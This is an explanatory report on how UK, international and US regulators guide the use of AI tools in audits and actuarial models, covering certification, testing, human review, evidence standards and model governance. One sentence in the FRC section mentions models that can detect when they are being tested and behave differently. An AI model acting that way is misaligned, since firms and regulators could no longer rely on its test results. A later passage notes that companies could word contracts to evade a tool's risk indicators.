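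The FRC groups the mitigations for deficient output into design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review. Firms decide how much of each they need. *FRC's AI Guidance for Audit, Explained*, by the software vendor DataSnipper, summarises a conference talk in which Ramana McConnon, the FRC's head of assurance technology, explained the trade-off between testing and review. A firm can tolerate more errors when it tests a tool if its auditors review the output very thoroughly, and it can review less if it tests more strictly.

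Many of the design measures make the model's task easier. A firm can split a complicated task into smaller ones, give the model a calculator and require it to cite a source for every statement. It can have a second model, preferably one with different biases, review the first one's output. It can also set fixed rules on which actions the tool may take and when it needs a person's approval.

Certification is a firm's internal process for approving a tool, and firms use it to meet their duties under the quality management standard ISQM (UK) 1. The FRC assumes that a firm certifies a tool for a particular use, because a language model may be good at one task and bad at another. A model that translates invoices well may be poor at spotting unusual clauses in a loan agreement, and tests of its translations would not reveal this. The acceptable error rate also depends on the use, since a missed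 detail matters less in a background briefing than in evidence for the audit opinion.

A firm may define a tool's use broadly or narrowly. Certifying it for "reviewing documents" avoids separate approvals for leases, loans and sales contracts, but requires more testing to gain the same confidence. Firms usually cannot inspect a model's training data or internal logic, so the FRC puts more weight on tests of its output. Firms should test ordinary, unusual and varied cases as well as known weaknesses. These tests are informative only if the tool behaves the same way on live audits, which may not be true of models that can detect when they are being tested.

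The FRC suggests recertifying a tool after a significant update, a change of use or a run of poor results. Before full certification, a firm can release the tool to a few teams, which often carry out the traditional procedure in full alongside it.

Education and governance cover when and how staff may use a tool. A firm might require auditors to choose prompts from a library that specialists have written and tested, especially if small changes in wording affect the results. The firm should also tell auditors about faults found in testing, such as a tendency to present wrong answers in confident language.

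Human reviewers need enough knowledge to recognise a bad output. The FRC suggests they could form their own view first, for instance by listing the main risks in a company's accounts before comparing their list with the tool's. For agentic tools, the FRC adds oversight during the work, at control points where a person examines an intermediate result or authorises the next step.

### How the six largest firms certified their tools

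For its *Thematic Review* (2025), the FRC asked BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC how they certified automated tools, only some of which used AI. It sent its questions in April 2024, then met the firms, inspected their policies and observed the certification processes for a small sample of tools. The findings were about a year old when the FRC published them, so they are a poor guide to what the firms do now.

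All six firms tested whether their tools worked as intended, but some had no formal written policy for certification, and some older tools had never been formally certified. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in the certification template, while others covered them in training and guidance. Firms typically recertified a tool only when it changed, and generally relied on the person responsible for it to notice the change. One firm also required recertification at least every three years.

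No firm formally measured how its tools affected audit quality. The firms mostly counted how many teams used the popular tools, typically for licensing purposes. They also acknowledged that AI posed risks that their existing processes might not address. Audit teams had already begun to use tools with AI in them, but the firms were still planning extra steps to address these risks, and the FRC urged them to take those steps as soon as possible. At that time the firms used generative AI only for chatbots and similar aids.

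### What firms should record

The FRC's *AI in audit*, published on the same day as the certification review, explains what firms should document about AI tools. Firms can keep most of this documentation centrally, including why they chose a model, how they tested it and what training they offer. Each audit file should show what the tool did, why the team considered it suitable and how they used its output. If the tool is unusual or was made for one client, more of the documentation belongs on the audit file.

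If a tool only helps with the work, for example by drafting documents, the team may not need to mention it on the file. This saves time, but it could make it hard for an inspector to tell how much of the file a machine wrote.

Firms also have to record how a tool is "appropriately explainable". An approximate account of which inputs most affected the result may be enough, and the FRC does not require firms to explain a model's inner workings.

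The FRC illustrates this with a fictional auditor looking for fraudulent journals (entries in a company's ledger). An AI model flags entries that are unusual for that ledger and shows which features made them unusual. The firm also runs fixed rules, because the model would not flag an entry that always goes to the wrong account.

In the example, the model flags several journals because their values are uncommon for their descriptions. The auditors find that the values are correct and realise that the similar journals the model did not flag may be the suspicious ones. Those journals turn out to be genuine but wrongly described. The auditors could work this out only because they knew why the model had flagged the first group.

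### A tool that chooses which contracts to test

The 2026 guidance has two hypothetical examples. In one, a tool summarises board minutes, and the auditor still has to read the minutes to check the summary. In the other, a tool helps to audit revenue, and the firm relies on it much more heavily.

Auditors often test revenue by selecting contracts that seem likely to cause errors and checking how the company accounted for them. In the FRC's example, the tool selects the contracts. It divides each contract into labelled passages, and a language model then follows a prewritten prompt to extract passages that may indicate risk. Some indicators, such as the word "refund" or a contract length above a set limit, need no interpretation. The model uses a separate prompt for each indicator that needs judgement, such as whether the customer gains control of a product gradually or all at once, which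 affects when the company can record the revenue. For these, it can also consult reference material that the firm compiled.

Another component combines the indicators into a risk score. Every contract that scores above a threshold goes into the sample, which the auditors test themselves. They can see which indicators the tool found and aim their tests at the relevant risk. The tool can refer uncertain cases to a person, but otherwise it follows a workflow that people designed.

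The FRC identifies four ways the selection could go wrong. The prompt may specify the wrong content, the model may extract the wrong passages, it may assess them incorrectly, or the firm may have set the weights or threshold badly. Accounting specialists therefore help write the prompts and set the weights. The model must cite the passages it relies on, which makes it less likely to fabricate content and makes its output easier to check. The firm tests each prompt separately and then the whole tool, using contracts from different sectors and with different terminology. Some are deliberately ambiguous, to test whether the model flags them for human help.

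The auditors only consider whether the tool's classifications fit what they know about the company, and watch for signs of a wider fault while they test the sample. The firm does not require anyone to check the classifications contract by contract, so it has to treat the tool's performance in certification as a good guide to its performance on live audits.

To decide how good the tool must be, the firm considers how much assurance it needs about revenue and how much its other procedures will provide. The tool and the tests on the selected contracts must supply the rest. If the tool seems too weak, the firm can lower the threshold so that more contracts enter the sample.

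Auditors might still misuse the tool by performing tests that do not match the risk in a contract, or by assuming they have no responsibility for the contracts that the tool passed over. The firm deals with this mainly through training. The main methodological risk is that the firm overestimates how well the tool finds risky contracts, and so claims more assurance than the procedure provides.

The FRC gives no error rates or threshold for the example, so a firm can copy the reasoning but can't tell from it how well its own tool should perform. The procedure doesn't require auditors to test any of the contracts the tool rejected, so they have to infer from the selected contracts whether something is wrong with the others.

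### When a fallible tool may be good enough

The FRC does not expect a tool to be perfect before a firm uses it. Auditors aim to reduce audit risk, the risk of approving accounts that contain a material misstatement, to an acceptably low level. The FRC argues that a firm may accept a higher chance of faulty output from an AI procedure if the procedure would, when working perfectly, reduce audit risk much more than the alternatives. The expected audit risk must still be lower than with the alternatives.

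In an invented example, a company has 10,000 contracts and has misstated the revenue from 50 of them. If auditors test a random sample of 100, they have only a 39.6% chance of including at least one of the 50. A tool that reads every contract and catches 80% of the misstated ones should flag 40. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the sound contracts, the auditors will have about 140 contracts to test. That is about 40% more work than testing the random sample, but it should find far more of the errors.

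But the 80% figure is an average from the firm's tests, and the tool may do much worse on a particular client. It may flag none of the 50 contracts if they all share wording that it misreads, which could easily happen if the company used one template. A dishonest company might even choose wording that avoids the tool's risk indicators, and the FRC's list of cases to test does not mention documents written to deceive the tool.

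Random sampling does not have this weakness, because a contract's wording does not affect its chance of selection. A firm could therefore add a random sample of the contracts the tool did not flag. If the tool had missed all 50, a random sample of 300 would have almost an 80% chance of including at least one. This would take a lot of extra work, but would give the auditors direct evidence of how the tool performed on that client.

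The comparison with random sampling also somewhat overstates the tool's benefit, because auditors already tend to pick the contracts that look risky to them. A firm that wants to use the FRC's argument needs to know how often its auditors find errors without the tool, as well as how often the tool fails. In 2024 the six largest firms were not formally measuring how their tools affected audit quality, so they would have struggled to compare the two.

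### Reception and limits

Practitioners have mostly welcomed the 2026 guidance, but they want more of it. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), Daniel Clark, who chairs the institute's Technology Faculty Board, praised the three risk categories but was disappointed to find automation bias "buried in just a single paragraph". The FRC mentions it briefly in several other places and recommends teaching staff strategies for avoiding it, but doesn't describe any.

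Clark also wanted advice on what to ask vendors, because most AI in audits comes as a feature of an existing product. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and tech, pointed out that smaller firms lack the specialist teams the FRC describes and rely heavily on outside suppliers. The FRC had aimed the guidance at the central technical teams that develop tools. According to DataSnipper, McConnon has since acknowledged that this wording was too narrow, because most firms buy their tools.

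When a vendor will not share enough information about a tool, the 2025 guidance suggests that the firm buying it may rely on independent assurance. However, Jones's *The risks and rewards of AI* reports ICAEW's comment that such assurance may be difficult to obtain in a new market.

Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the audit firm RSM told ICAEW that there was healthy demand for the guidance but that some readers had found it dense. He was in the working group that helped develop it, which includes representatives of eight audit firms. Their involvement probably made the advice more practical and may partly explain why the FRC leaves so much to firms' judgement.

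The FRC's guidance covers only risks to audit quality on the engagements where firms use the tools. It mentions cybersecurity, cost and the gradual loss of human expertise but does not address them. Omitting the loss of expertise is awkward because human review depends on that expertise. Auditors who have always relied on a tool to read contracts may never learn to notice what it misses.

Human review may also become less common. McConnon said the level of review the FRC now expects could look very different within a few years. In November 2026, KPMG announced its first AI-based audit of a UK-listed company, a pilot on a member of the FTSE 250 share index. According to The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026), KPMG said the technology produced better questions than its accountants did about parts of the client's finances,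 though people still had to intervene. KPMG was judging its own system, so this is weak evidence that firms can safely cut back on review.

The FRC has little evidence of its own so far. Its inspections lag about a year behind the audits, and most early uses of generative AI were in office tasks, not audit procedures. McConnon said that later in 2026 the FRC would review how the eight largest firms use generative AI, but it appears to have published no findings by early December.

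## International and American auditing standards

The FRC adapts its auditing standards from those of the IAASB, so much of what UK auditors must do when they use AI depends on international rules. The IAASB is revising three of its core International Standards on Auditing (ISAs): ISA 500 on audit evidence, ISA 330 on auditors' responses to the risks they identify, and ISA 520 on analytical procedures, in which auditors compare a company's figures with what they would expect. The IAASB (2026) published the drafts on 5 August 2026 and asked for comments by 15 December.

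Auditors will have to follow the revised standards once the IAASB finalises them and individual countries adopt them. The IAASB is also publishing a series of non-binding guides on managing AI tools. American auditors follow separate rules, set by the PCAOB for audits of listed companies and by the AICPA for audits of private ones.

### The IAASB's policy on technology

In September 2024, the IAASB adopted a Technology Position that guides all its work on standards. The position commits the board to "actively facilitating" the appropriate use of technology and, in suitable cases, encouraging it (IAASB, 2024). One of its eight actions is to remove barriers from the standards, including those that auditors wrongly believe exist. For example, an auditor who believes that inspectors will accept only a hand-picked sample may avoid a better method that the standards already allow.

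The board also keeps a list of technology problems it may need to address. The first edition, the IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025), gave high priority to whether auditors should have to decide if an audit needs technology. No standard explicitly required this, although some audits may be nearly impossible without technology. An auditor of a cryptocurrency miner, for example, may need software that reads the blockchain to verify the company's sales and purchases. In the August drafts, the board dealt with auditors' tools mainly through a guidance appendix to ISA 500.

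The catalogue gave low priority to whether better tools should change the meaning of reasonable assurance. The IAASB holds that the aim of an audit stays the same whatever methods the auditor uses. Investors may disagree. Auditors who test 60 contracts out of 10,000 and miss a fraud can explain that they only took a sample, but they can't say this if their software read all 10,000.

### Evaluating information instead of considering it

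ISA 500 currently requires auditors to consider the relevance and reliability of the information they use as evidence. The draft would require them to evaluate both, according to *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's auditing standards board (AUASB). The change matters because an auditor can consider information only briefly, but evaluating it should lead to a conclusion, and an inspector can ask what supports that conclusion.

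Information is relevant if it bears on the question the auditor is asking. A delivery note helps to show that goods left the warehouse, but it is little evidence of whether the customer will pay. To judge reliability, auditors would consider the source of the information and one or more of five attributes: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would choose the attributes that matter for the purpose of the test, and the IAASB does not intend the five as a checklist.

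Auditors would have less choice about information produced by the company they are auditing, because they would still have to evaluate its accuracy and completeness to the extent necessary. The draft clarifies that this rule includes outside information the company has processed in its own systems, such as market prices loaded into a valuation model.

The draft also adds a requirement for auditors to obtain evidence about the reliability of information, which they could do by testing the company's controls over it or performing other procedures on it. Information would become audit evidence only after an auditor had applied audit procedures to it, so a firm could not turn an AI summary into evidence just by saving it in the audit file.

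The IAASB also wants to delete a phrase about accepting records and documents as genuine from ISA 200, the standard on an auditor's overall objectives. The deletion makes sense now that anyone can quickly produce a convincing fake invoice. Auditors still would not have to consider the authenticity of every document, which would be impossible in a large audit.

The board decided against adding specific documentation requirements to ISA 500. Auditors must already document their work under a separate standard, but a specific rule would have made it easier for inspectors to see how an auditor judged the output of an AI tool.

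### Applying the five attributes to an AI summary

In an invented example, a supermarket chain bought £50 million of goods from a supplier during the year and recorded £2 million of income from the supplier's rebate. An auditor gives the 60-page supply agreement to an AI tool, which reports that the chain earns a 4% rebate if its purchases exceed £40 million. The recorded income therefore looks right.

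| Attribute | What might be wrong | How the auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The tool misread the rebate rate | Compare the rate with the page that the tool cites |
| Completeness | The tool left out a condition, or never received a later amendment | Read all the rebate terms and ask the supplier about amendments |
| Authenticity | Somebody at the chain altered the agreement | Obtain a copy directly from the supplier |
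| Absence of bias | The prompt asked only for terms that support the rebate | Ask the tool for terms that reduce or cancel it |
| Credibility | The terms came from a salesperson with no authority to agree them | Confirm them with a senior person at the supplier |

Suppose the agreement pays the rebate only on purchases above £40 million, and the tool's summary leaves out this condition. The correct income is then 4% of £10 million, or £400,000, and the chain has overstated it by £1.6 million. Every figure in the summary is accurate, and an auditor who checks only the page the tool cites could easily miss the error if the condition is on another page.

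A better tool would reduce the risk of an inaccurate or incomplete summary, but it would summarise a forged agreement as accurately as a genuine one, so the auditor has to assess the agreement as well as the summary.

If the chain's staff produced the summary, it is information from the company, and the auditor has to evaluate its accuracy and completeness. If the auditor's own firm produced it, the firm's earlier testing of the tool is some evidence that the summary is accurate, but it cannot rule out a mistake about this agreement. The summary may be enough for a £5,000 rebate, but the auditor should probably read the relevant clauses if the rebate is large enough to affect the audit opinion.

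### Dropping compulsory substantive procedures

Auditors use substantive procedures to look for misstatements in the accounts. They may test details, for instance by comparing recorded sales with invoices, or compare a whole account with an expected figure. They can also test the company's controls, such as its process for approving payments, to judge whether errors were likely to get through.

Under paragraph 18 of the current ISA 330, auditors must perform substantive procedures on every material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure, even if they think the risk of misstatement is low. The IAASB proposes to delete this paragraph. It wants auditors to rely more on their risk assessments, and it strengthened the requirements for those assessments when it revised ISA 315 in 2019.

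Auditors could also respond to a risk by testing controls alone, but only if the risk was not significant, it would not be towards the higher end of the scale even without controls, and the controls reduced it to an acceptably low level.

In return, the board would add some protection by requiring auditors to step back and evaluate whether their tests had produced enough suitable evidence to respond to the risks. Auditors also could not favour evidence that supports the company's figures or leave out evidence that contradicts them. In its consultation document *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) expects auditors to spend more time documenting decisions not to test material items.

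The proposal would spare auditors work that rarely finds anything. If a company has owned the same office for twenty years, unchanged, a compulsory test may add little. But paragraph 18 also gives auditors a second chance to find a problem when their risk assessment is wrong. Suppose an AI tool for finding unusual transactions misses a problem in a £12 million account, and the auditor agrees that the account carries no risk. The auditor still has to test the account under the current rule, but it might not be tested under the draft.

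AI also weakens the argument about cost, because software can run simple tests on a whole account in minutes. The IAASB could keep a minimum test for every material item and let auditors automate most of the work. The board has asked for views on the alternatives it considered, so the final standard may differ from the draft.

The draft makes a smaller change that could help firms that use new methods. The current definition limits substantive procedures to tests of details and substantive analytical procedures. The draft definition "includes" these two, so an AI procedure that fits neither description could also qualify.

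### AI as a control and as a source of predictions

An ordinary automated control, such as a program that blocks every payment without a matching order, works the same way until somebody changes it. An auditor can therefore test it a few times and then check that nobody altered it during the year. This may not be enough for an AI model that blocks suspicious payments, since it might treat two similar invoices differently or change its behaviour after an update. The draft of ISA 330 includes guidance on how emerging technologies may affect the consistency of automated controls. An auditor may need to test an AI control several times during the year and may not be able to rely much on last year's results.

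ISA 520 would become more specific about substantive analytical procedures. An auditor would have to predict a figure precisely enough to detect a misstatement and decide in advance how large a difference from the recorded figure to accept. That difference could not exceed performance materiality, an amount that auditors set below overall materiality to allow for errors they don't find.

For example, suppose a landlord lets 200 flats at an average of £1,000 a month, so the auditor expects annual rent of £2.4 million. The landlord has recorded £2.7 million. If the auditor's threshold is £100,000, the £300,000 difference is too large to accept, and the auditor must investigate whether the accounts contain a misstatement.

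A machine-learning model might predict the rent more closely by allowing for empty flats and seasonal changes. But if the landlord has been inventing tenants for years and the model learned from the landlord's own records, it will predict the invented rent too, and a close match between predicted and recorded rent would wrongly reassure the auditor. The draft addresses this by linking the precision of the prediction to the reliability of the information behind it.

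### Rules for the 2030 accounts

The IAASB approved the drafts unanimously in June 2026 (IAASB, *Latest On Our Projects*, 2026). It aims to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2027, according to its work plan (IAASB, 2026). It proposes that they take effect at least 18 months after approval, so that countries have time to translate and adopt them.

If the board approves the new rules in December 2027, they could apply to accounting periods that begin from about mid-2029. For companies that report by calendar year, they would first apply to audits of the 2030 accounts, eight years after the IAASB first consulted on a new evidence standard.

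A process this slow favours technology-neutral rules, such as those in the IESBA Code, though auditors may struggle to apply them to particular tools. New Zealand's auditing board planned to look for such problems early by having three or four firms try out parts of the proposals before it sent its comments to the IAASB, according to its August meeting papers (NZAuASB, 2026).

### What the roundtable participants wanted

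Two further standards govern how firms manage AI tools. ISQM 1 requires an audit firm to identify risks to the quality of its work, respond to them and monitor whether its responses work. ISA 220 (Revised) makes the lead partner responsible for quality on each audit. A firm might approve a contract-reading tool under ISQM 1, while the lead partner decides whether the audit team has used it properly.

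In June 2025 the IAASB began to study how firms were applying these standards to AI. Its *Technology Quality Management Workstream* explains that the board started from the hypothesis that its existing standards, with some extra support, could manage the new risks.

The IAASB then held eight roundtables with 243 participants. Its *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026) shows that 93 came from accounting firms, 38 were regulators or audit oversight authorities, and only 5 were investors or other users of accounts. Participants described using AI to find anomalies, test transactions in detail and check that figures agree across a set of financial statements. They expected AI agents to eventually run whole audit processes, but considered human oversight "non-negotiable".

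The participants broadly supported the board's hypothesis. They regarded the standards as resilient but wanted more practical help with tools that are opaque, adapt over time or give varying answers. Firms found it hard to decide whether such a tool was fit for purpose, how to monitor it and how to supervise work done with it. Some had introduced several levels of certification or procedures for reporting unusual behaviour, but practice varied widely. Participants also asked regulators to interpret the standards more consistently.

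Like the professional bodies' support for IESBA's approach, this is weaker evidence than it appears, because accounting firms were the largest group of participants. The summary does not show whether regulators and investors were equally satisfied. Still, the participants' requests were fairly demanding. They wanted clear responsibility for each tool, openness about its limitations, strong data security and enough explanation of its output for the intended use.

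The IAASB chose guidance over new standards. This is reasonable if firms are confused about what the standards mean, but it will have less effect on a firm that understands its duties and wants to spend as little as possible on them.

### Approving tools that vendors won't explain

Smaller firms license most of their tools. According to the 2025 catalogue, vendors usually limit what they disclose about how they built a product, to protect their intellectual property. Leaders of some smaller firms had become reluctant to license tools because they wanted to avoid regulators' scrutiny.

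A small firm could test the product itself. Suppose a vendor advertises a contract-reading tool as 97% accurate but will not reveal which contracts it tested. The firm runs the tool on 100 old contracts that its auditors have already read, and finds no mistakes. It can then be 95% confident that the tool makes mistakes on fewer than about 3% of similar contracts. To be equally confident that the error rate is below 1%, it would need about 300 contracts with no mistakes.

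The firm would need to repeat the test after each significant update, so it should ask for a contract term requiring advance notice, though it may have little bargaining power.

The catalogue also covers audit teams that find or build tools without their firm's approval. These tools should meet the same quality standards as approved ones. That may be hard to enforce when an auditor can build a working tool in an afternoon by describing it to an AI model.

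The IAASB has no authority over software vendors, but its expert group on quality management includes people from the audit software suppliers Caseware and Inflo, as well as from seven large audit networks and several regulators. An agreed list of facts that vendors should disclose would probably help small firms more than further advice to ask good questions.

### Guides until mid-2027

The IAASB published the first of four guides in November 2026. According to the IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*, Guide 1 explains what an AI-enabled tool is, the stages of its life cycle, who is responsible for quality and how to assess the risks. The guides explain how ISQM 1 and ISA 220 already apply, and add no requirements.

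The IAASB originally planned to focus the series on generative AI tools. In September 2026 it widened the scope to all AI-enabled tools, so the series will also be relevant to a model that only scores transactions for risk.

| Guide | Subject | Planned publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common concepts and risk assessment | Published November 2026 |
| 2 | What firms should do before they release a tool | January or February 2027 |
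| 3 | How audit teams should use and oversee tools | April or May 2027 |
| 4 | Monitoring tools and correcting problems, in a combined edition of all four guides | July or August 2027 |

These dates depend on the board's approval and may change. A firm choosing a tool for audits of 2026 accounts can use the definitions in Guide 1, but the guide on testing tools before release, which has some of the most practical advice, will arrive when many of those audits are already under way. UK firms can use the FRC's guidance in the meantime. The IAASB may revise Guide 1 as it writes the other guides.

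Any binding changes will come through the August drafts, which include technology-related amendments to ISQM 1 and ISA 220. One amendment replaces "automated tools and techniques" with "technological tools". Auditors had been unsure whether the old term covered a simple spreadsheet calculation.

The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) published a report on technology in audits on 20 April 2026, its second in two years. Mondo Visione's *International Forum Of Independent Audit Regulators Published The New Report* (2026) says it covers recent trends in tools such as AI and the measures that regulators expect firms to take to improve audit quality. According to Acts Online's *IFIAR* (2026), firms are adopting AI and data analytics to work more efficiently and reduce repetitive tasks, and the regulators consider a human-led approach essential. IFIAR's report creates no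 duties for auditors, but its members inspect audit firms in 56 jurisdictions, so agreement among them could make inspections much more consistent.

### The PCAOB's rules on technology-assisted analysis

The PCAOB adopted binding rules sooner, but on a narrower subject. In June 2024 it amended two standards, AS 1105 on audit evidence and AS 2301 on responses to risk, to deal with technology-assisted analysis, which means using software to analyse electronic information. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, approved the amendments that August. The PCAOB set them to apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, which for calendar-year companies means the 2026 accounts.

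One amendment concerns transactions that an auditor's software picks out. For example, an auditor might compare two million sales with delivery and payment records and find 1,800 that do not match. AS 2301 requires the auditor to consider whether these sales are misstatements, whether they point to a weak control and whether they reveal a risk the auditor had overlooked. The auditor cannot dismiss them just because they make up less than 0.1% of the total.

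Auditors may also use one analysis for several purposes, such as looking for risks and testing whether sales are genuine, provided it achieves each one. A chart showing an unusual rise in December sales may help identify a risk, but it does not prove that any particular sale took place.

AS 1105 now deals with electronic information that a company receives from outside and passes to its auditor, such as customers' orders or bank data. The auditor has to understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and then test whether the company changed it or test the controls that should prevent improper changes. These checks would be useful if a company used AI to convert thousands of customer emails into a table of orders, because the conversion might introduce errors.

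But the amendments contain no requirements specific to AI, such as how firms should approve a language model, how much of its output they should check or how they should supervise an agent. The rule on investigating items also assumes that the auditor sets the criteria for selecting them. This works well for a program that finds sales without delivery records, but is harder to apply to an agent that selects items by its own criteria and cannot reliably explain its choices. The auditor would still have general duties to supervise the work and obtain enough evidence, but the new text would provide little guidance.

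PCAOB staff looked at generative AI separately in 2024 and reported that the firms they spoke to were using it mainly for administrative work and research. Those findings are now too old to show how firms use AI, and the technology can now do much more than draft emails. The PCAOB has a staff member in the IAASB's expert group, so the international guides may influence American practice even though US auditors of listed companies do not follow the IAASB's standards.

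### The AICPA's rules for private companies

American auditors of private companies have worked with attributes similar to the IAASB's five for several years. The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board began reviewing its evidence standard in August 2017, partly because companies and their auditors were using new technologies. The revised standard, SAS 142, took effect for periods ending on or after 15 December 2022. It requires auditors to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, and it lists accuracy, completeness, authenticity and susceptibility to bias among the factors that affect reliability.

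Before it finalises ISA 500, the IAASB could therefore find out whether American auditors changed their tests after 2022 or mainly added new wording to their files.

In October 2026 the AICPA issued a practice aid on AI. *AICPA Practice Aid Provides Guidance to Auditors on AI Use* (Bramwell, 2026) describes its two main subjects: a company's use of AI in its financial reporting or controls, and an auditor's use of AI in the audit. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) explains that auditors should find out early how much a company relies on AI, including AI outside the accounting department. For instance, a hotel group's accountants might use no AI, but an AI agent on its booking website might decide which guests receive refunds, which would affect the group's revenue.

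The practice aid also distinguishes AI from standard automation, because the difference may change the auditor's assessment of risk. An AI model's mistakes may vary, so the auditor may have to examine many more transactions than with a faulty formula to estimate the total error. The practice aid is guidance and sets no binding number, so auditors must still decide under SAS 142 whether they have enough evidence.

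## Actuarial guidance on AI models

Actuaries had rules about models long before they used AI, because models produce most of their figures. A pension valuation, for example, depends on assumptions about inflation, wages and how long people live, and the actuary may have retired before anyone learns whether those assumptions were right. If a scheme pays 1,000 pensioners £10,000 a year each, and they live a year longer on average than predicted, it needs about £10 million more, before allowing for investment returns.

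Actuarial bodies have mostly applied their existing rules to AI instead of writing new ones. This works fairly well for machine-learning models that predict numbers, such as the cost of insurance claims. The same rules are harder to apply to a large language model, which may draft reports, write code and summarise medical records.

### The IAA's three papers

The International Actuarial Association (IAA), whose members are national actuarial bodies, published three papers on AI dated November 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* covers who is responsible for a model and how an organisation should control it. *Testing of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* and *Documentation of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* supplement the framework.

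The IAA describes the papers as educational and states in each one that the paper sets no requirements, even where the wording might suggest otherwise. The papers give advice on every stage of a model's life.

| Stage | What the IAA suggests |
|---|---|
| Design | Define the model's purpose and limits; decide how much to automate and where a person should review the result |
| Data | Check that the data are current, complete and representative of the people the model will affect; record their sources and weaknesses in a data card |
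| Building | Record in a model card why the team chose this kind of model, what it assumes and where nobody should use it |
| Testing | Test accuracy, fairness, explainability and robustness, using data the model has not seen |
| Validation | Have a knowledgeable person who did not build the model check it, unless the burden would be out of proportion to the risk |
| Approval | Send high-risk models to a governance committee once the team has dealt with the validator's findings |
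| Release | Record a sign-off, give users a guide and provide a way to correct harm |
| Monitoring | Set limits for errors and drift, with alerts when the model crosses them; log every version |
| Retirement | Withdraw the model when it no longer suits its purpose, and study its record for lessons |

The work each stage needs depends on the model's risk. Insurers often rate their models as high, medium or low risk according to their complexity and financial effect. The IAA suggests also considering how independently an AI system acts, how well people can explain it and how far it depends on outside suppliers. Insurers would probably rate a model that sorts incoming post as low risk and one that rejects life insurance applications as high risk.

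Each model should also have an owner, who stays accountable for it from design to retirement. Otherwise, when data scientists build a model, a vendor supplies part of it and an actuary relies on the result, each could assume that somebody else had checked it. Actuaries remain accountable for using a vendor's model. The IAA encourages them to validate the model's results independently and to make sure the contract allows audits of the model.

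The IAA sorts AI models into three groups by how easily people can explain them. Anyone can follow a small decision tree. With a neural network, an actuary can usually find out which inputs matter most but can't easily explain how it calculated a particular result. With a large language model, even the importance of each input is hard to explain. The IAA acknowledges that the boundaries are loose, since a decision tree with thousands of branches is not transparent.

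The papers are less clear about which models they cover. The IAA distinguishes AI models from traditional ones by their "adaptive and autonomous features", but the first group in its list of AI models includes generalised linear models (GLMs), a statistical method that insurers have used for decades. A GLM does not normally adapt or act by itself. An insurer that took the list literally might have to treat most of its existing pricing models as AI.

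The testing paper has the most practical detail, including measures for each property. To measure fairness, for example, an actuary can compare a model's error rates for different groups. The IAA accepts that fairness has many definitions and that choosing one is often a business decision for the insurer.

Its definition of "equalised odds" is also wrong. A model normally satisfies equalised odds if its true positive and false positive rates are the same for every group, but the IAA refers to true positives and false negatives. The true positive and false negative rates always add up to 100%, so groups that match on one also match on the other. Suppose a fraud model catches 80% of fraudulent claims from both younger and older customers, but wrongly flags 2% of honest claims from younger customers and 6% from older ones. It would pass the IAA's version of the test, even though honest older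 customers would be three times as likely as honest younger ones to face an investigation.

The IAA can affect binding rules more directly through International Standard of Actuarial Practice 1 (ISAP 1), its model standard on general actuarial practice. ISAP 1 binds actuaries only where a national standard setter adopts it. In *Exposure Draft of Proposed Revisions to International Standard of Actuarial Practice 1*, Martin (2025) gave the growing use of AI as one reason for updating the 2018 text. The IAA circulated a near-final version in April 2026 and took comments until 29 May, according to Martin's *Proposed Final Draft of Revisions to International Standard of Actuarial Practice 1* (2026). The IAA does not appear to have adopted the revised standard by early December.

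The IAA has added more educational papers to its *Artificial Intelligence Task Force Reference Materials*. One covers how to write prompts for generative AI, which the November papers barely discuss. The governance paper notes that validating generative models can be especially difficult but gives little advice on how to do it.

### What TAS 100 requires in the UK

Principle 5 of the FRC's Technical Actuarial Standard 100 (TAS 100) is binding on British actuaries. It requires them to ensure that the models they use in technical actuarial work are fit for purpose, with enough controls and testing for others to rely on the results. They must understand each model, make sure it has appropriate governance, identify any material bias and consider the implications of its limitations.

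The FRC first commissioned the Government Actuary's Department to research the use of AI and machine learning in UK actuarial work. The department surveyed 104 people and held 20 interviews, and the FRC published the results in 2023. In October 2024 the FRC issued *Technical Actuarial Guidance* (2024) on models, which confirms that Principle 5 covers AI. *FRC publishes updated actuarial guidance on the use of AI* (2024) lists bias, understanding and communication, governance, and stability as the subjects of the guidance's new examples. The FRC calls the guidance "persuasive not prescriptive", so an actuary can comply with the standard in other ways.

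Principle 5 also covers vendors' models and open-source code that actuaries use in their technical work, but it does not cover every model that affects an actuary's figures. Suppose an insurer's data scientists build a model that predicts how many customers will renew, and an actuary uses the prediction in a profit forecast. She must make sure the prediction is an appropriate assumption, but she is not responsible for whether the model meets Principle 5. If building the model was not technical actuarial work, the principle does not apply to it.

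The FRC is fairly strict about actuaries understanding the models they use. Actuaries who can't follow a model's workings directly may analyse its behaviour instead. For example, they can plot how the average prediction changes as one input changes, or calculate Shapley values, which measure how much each input contributed to a prediction. If they still don't understand the model, they may be unable to comply with TAS 100 and may need to reconsider using the model.

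In one of the FRC's examples, an actuary compares a motor insurer's GLM with four more complex models. The GLM is the least accurate but the easiest to understand. The actuary recommends a complex model that ranks fourth out of five for accuracy, because it can be explained as well as the GLM with relatively little extra analysis. A more accurate model scores equally well for explainability only after more of this analysis, and the techniques used are themselves models with limitations. Shapley values, for instance, may assume that inputs are independent, although a car's value and engine size usually rise together.

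The example is helpful because it shows an actuary giving up accuracy for a stated reason. However, the explainability rankings depend on the actuary's own judgement, and the FRC does not suggest how much accuracy is worth giving up.

All the detailed AI examples involve models that predict numbers. The FRC notes that generative AI may need different steps but does not say which ones. An actuary who asks a language model to write the code for a pension valuation must still make sure the finished valuation model works. It is less clear how Principle 5 applies to a language model that only drafts the report.

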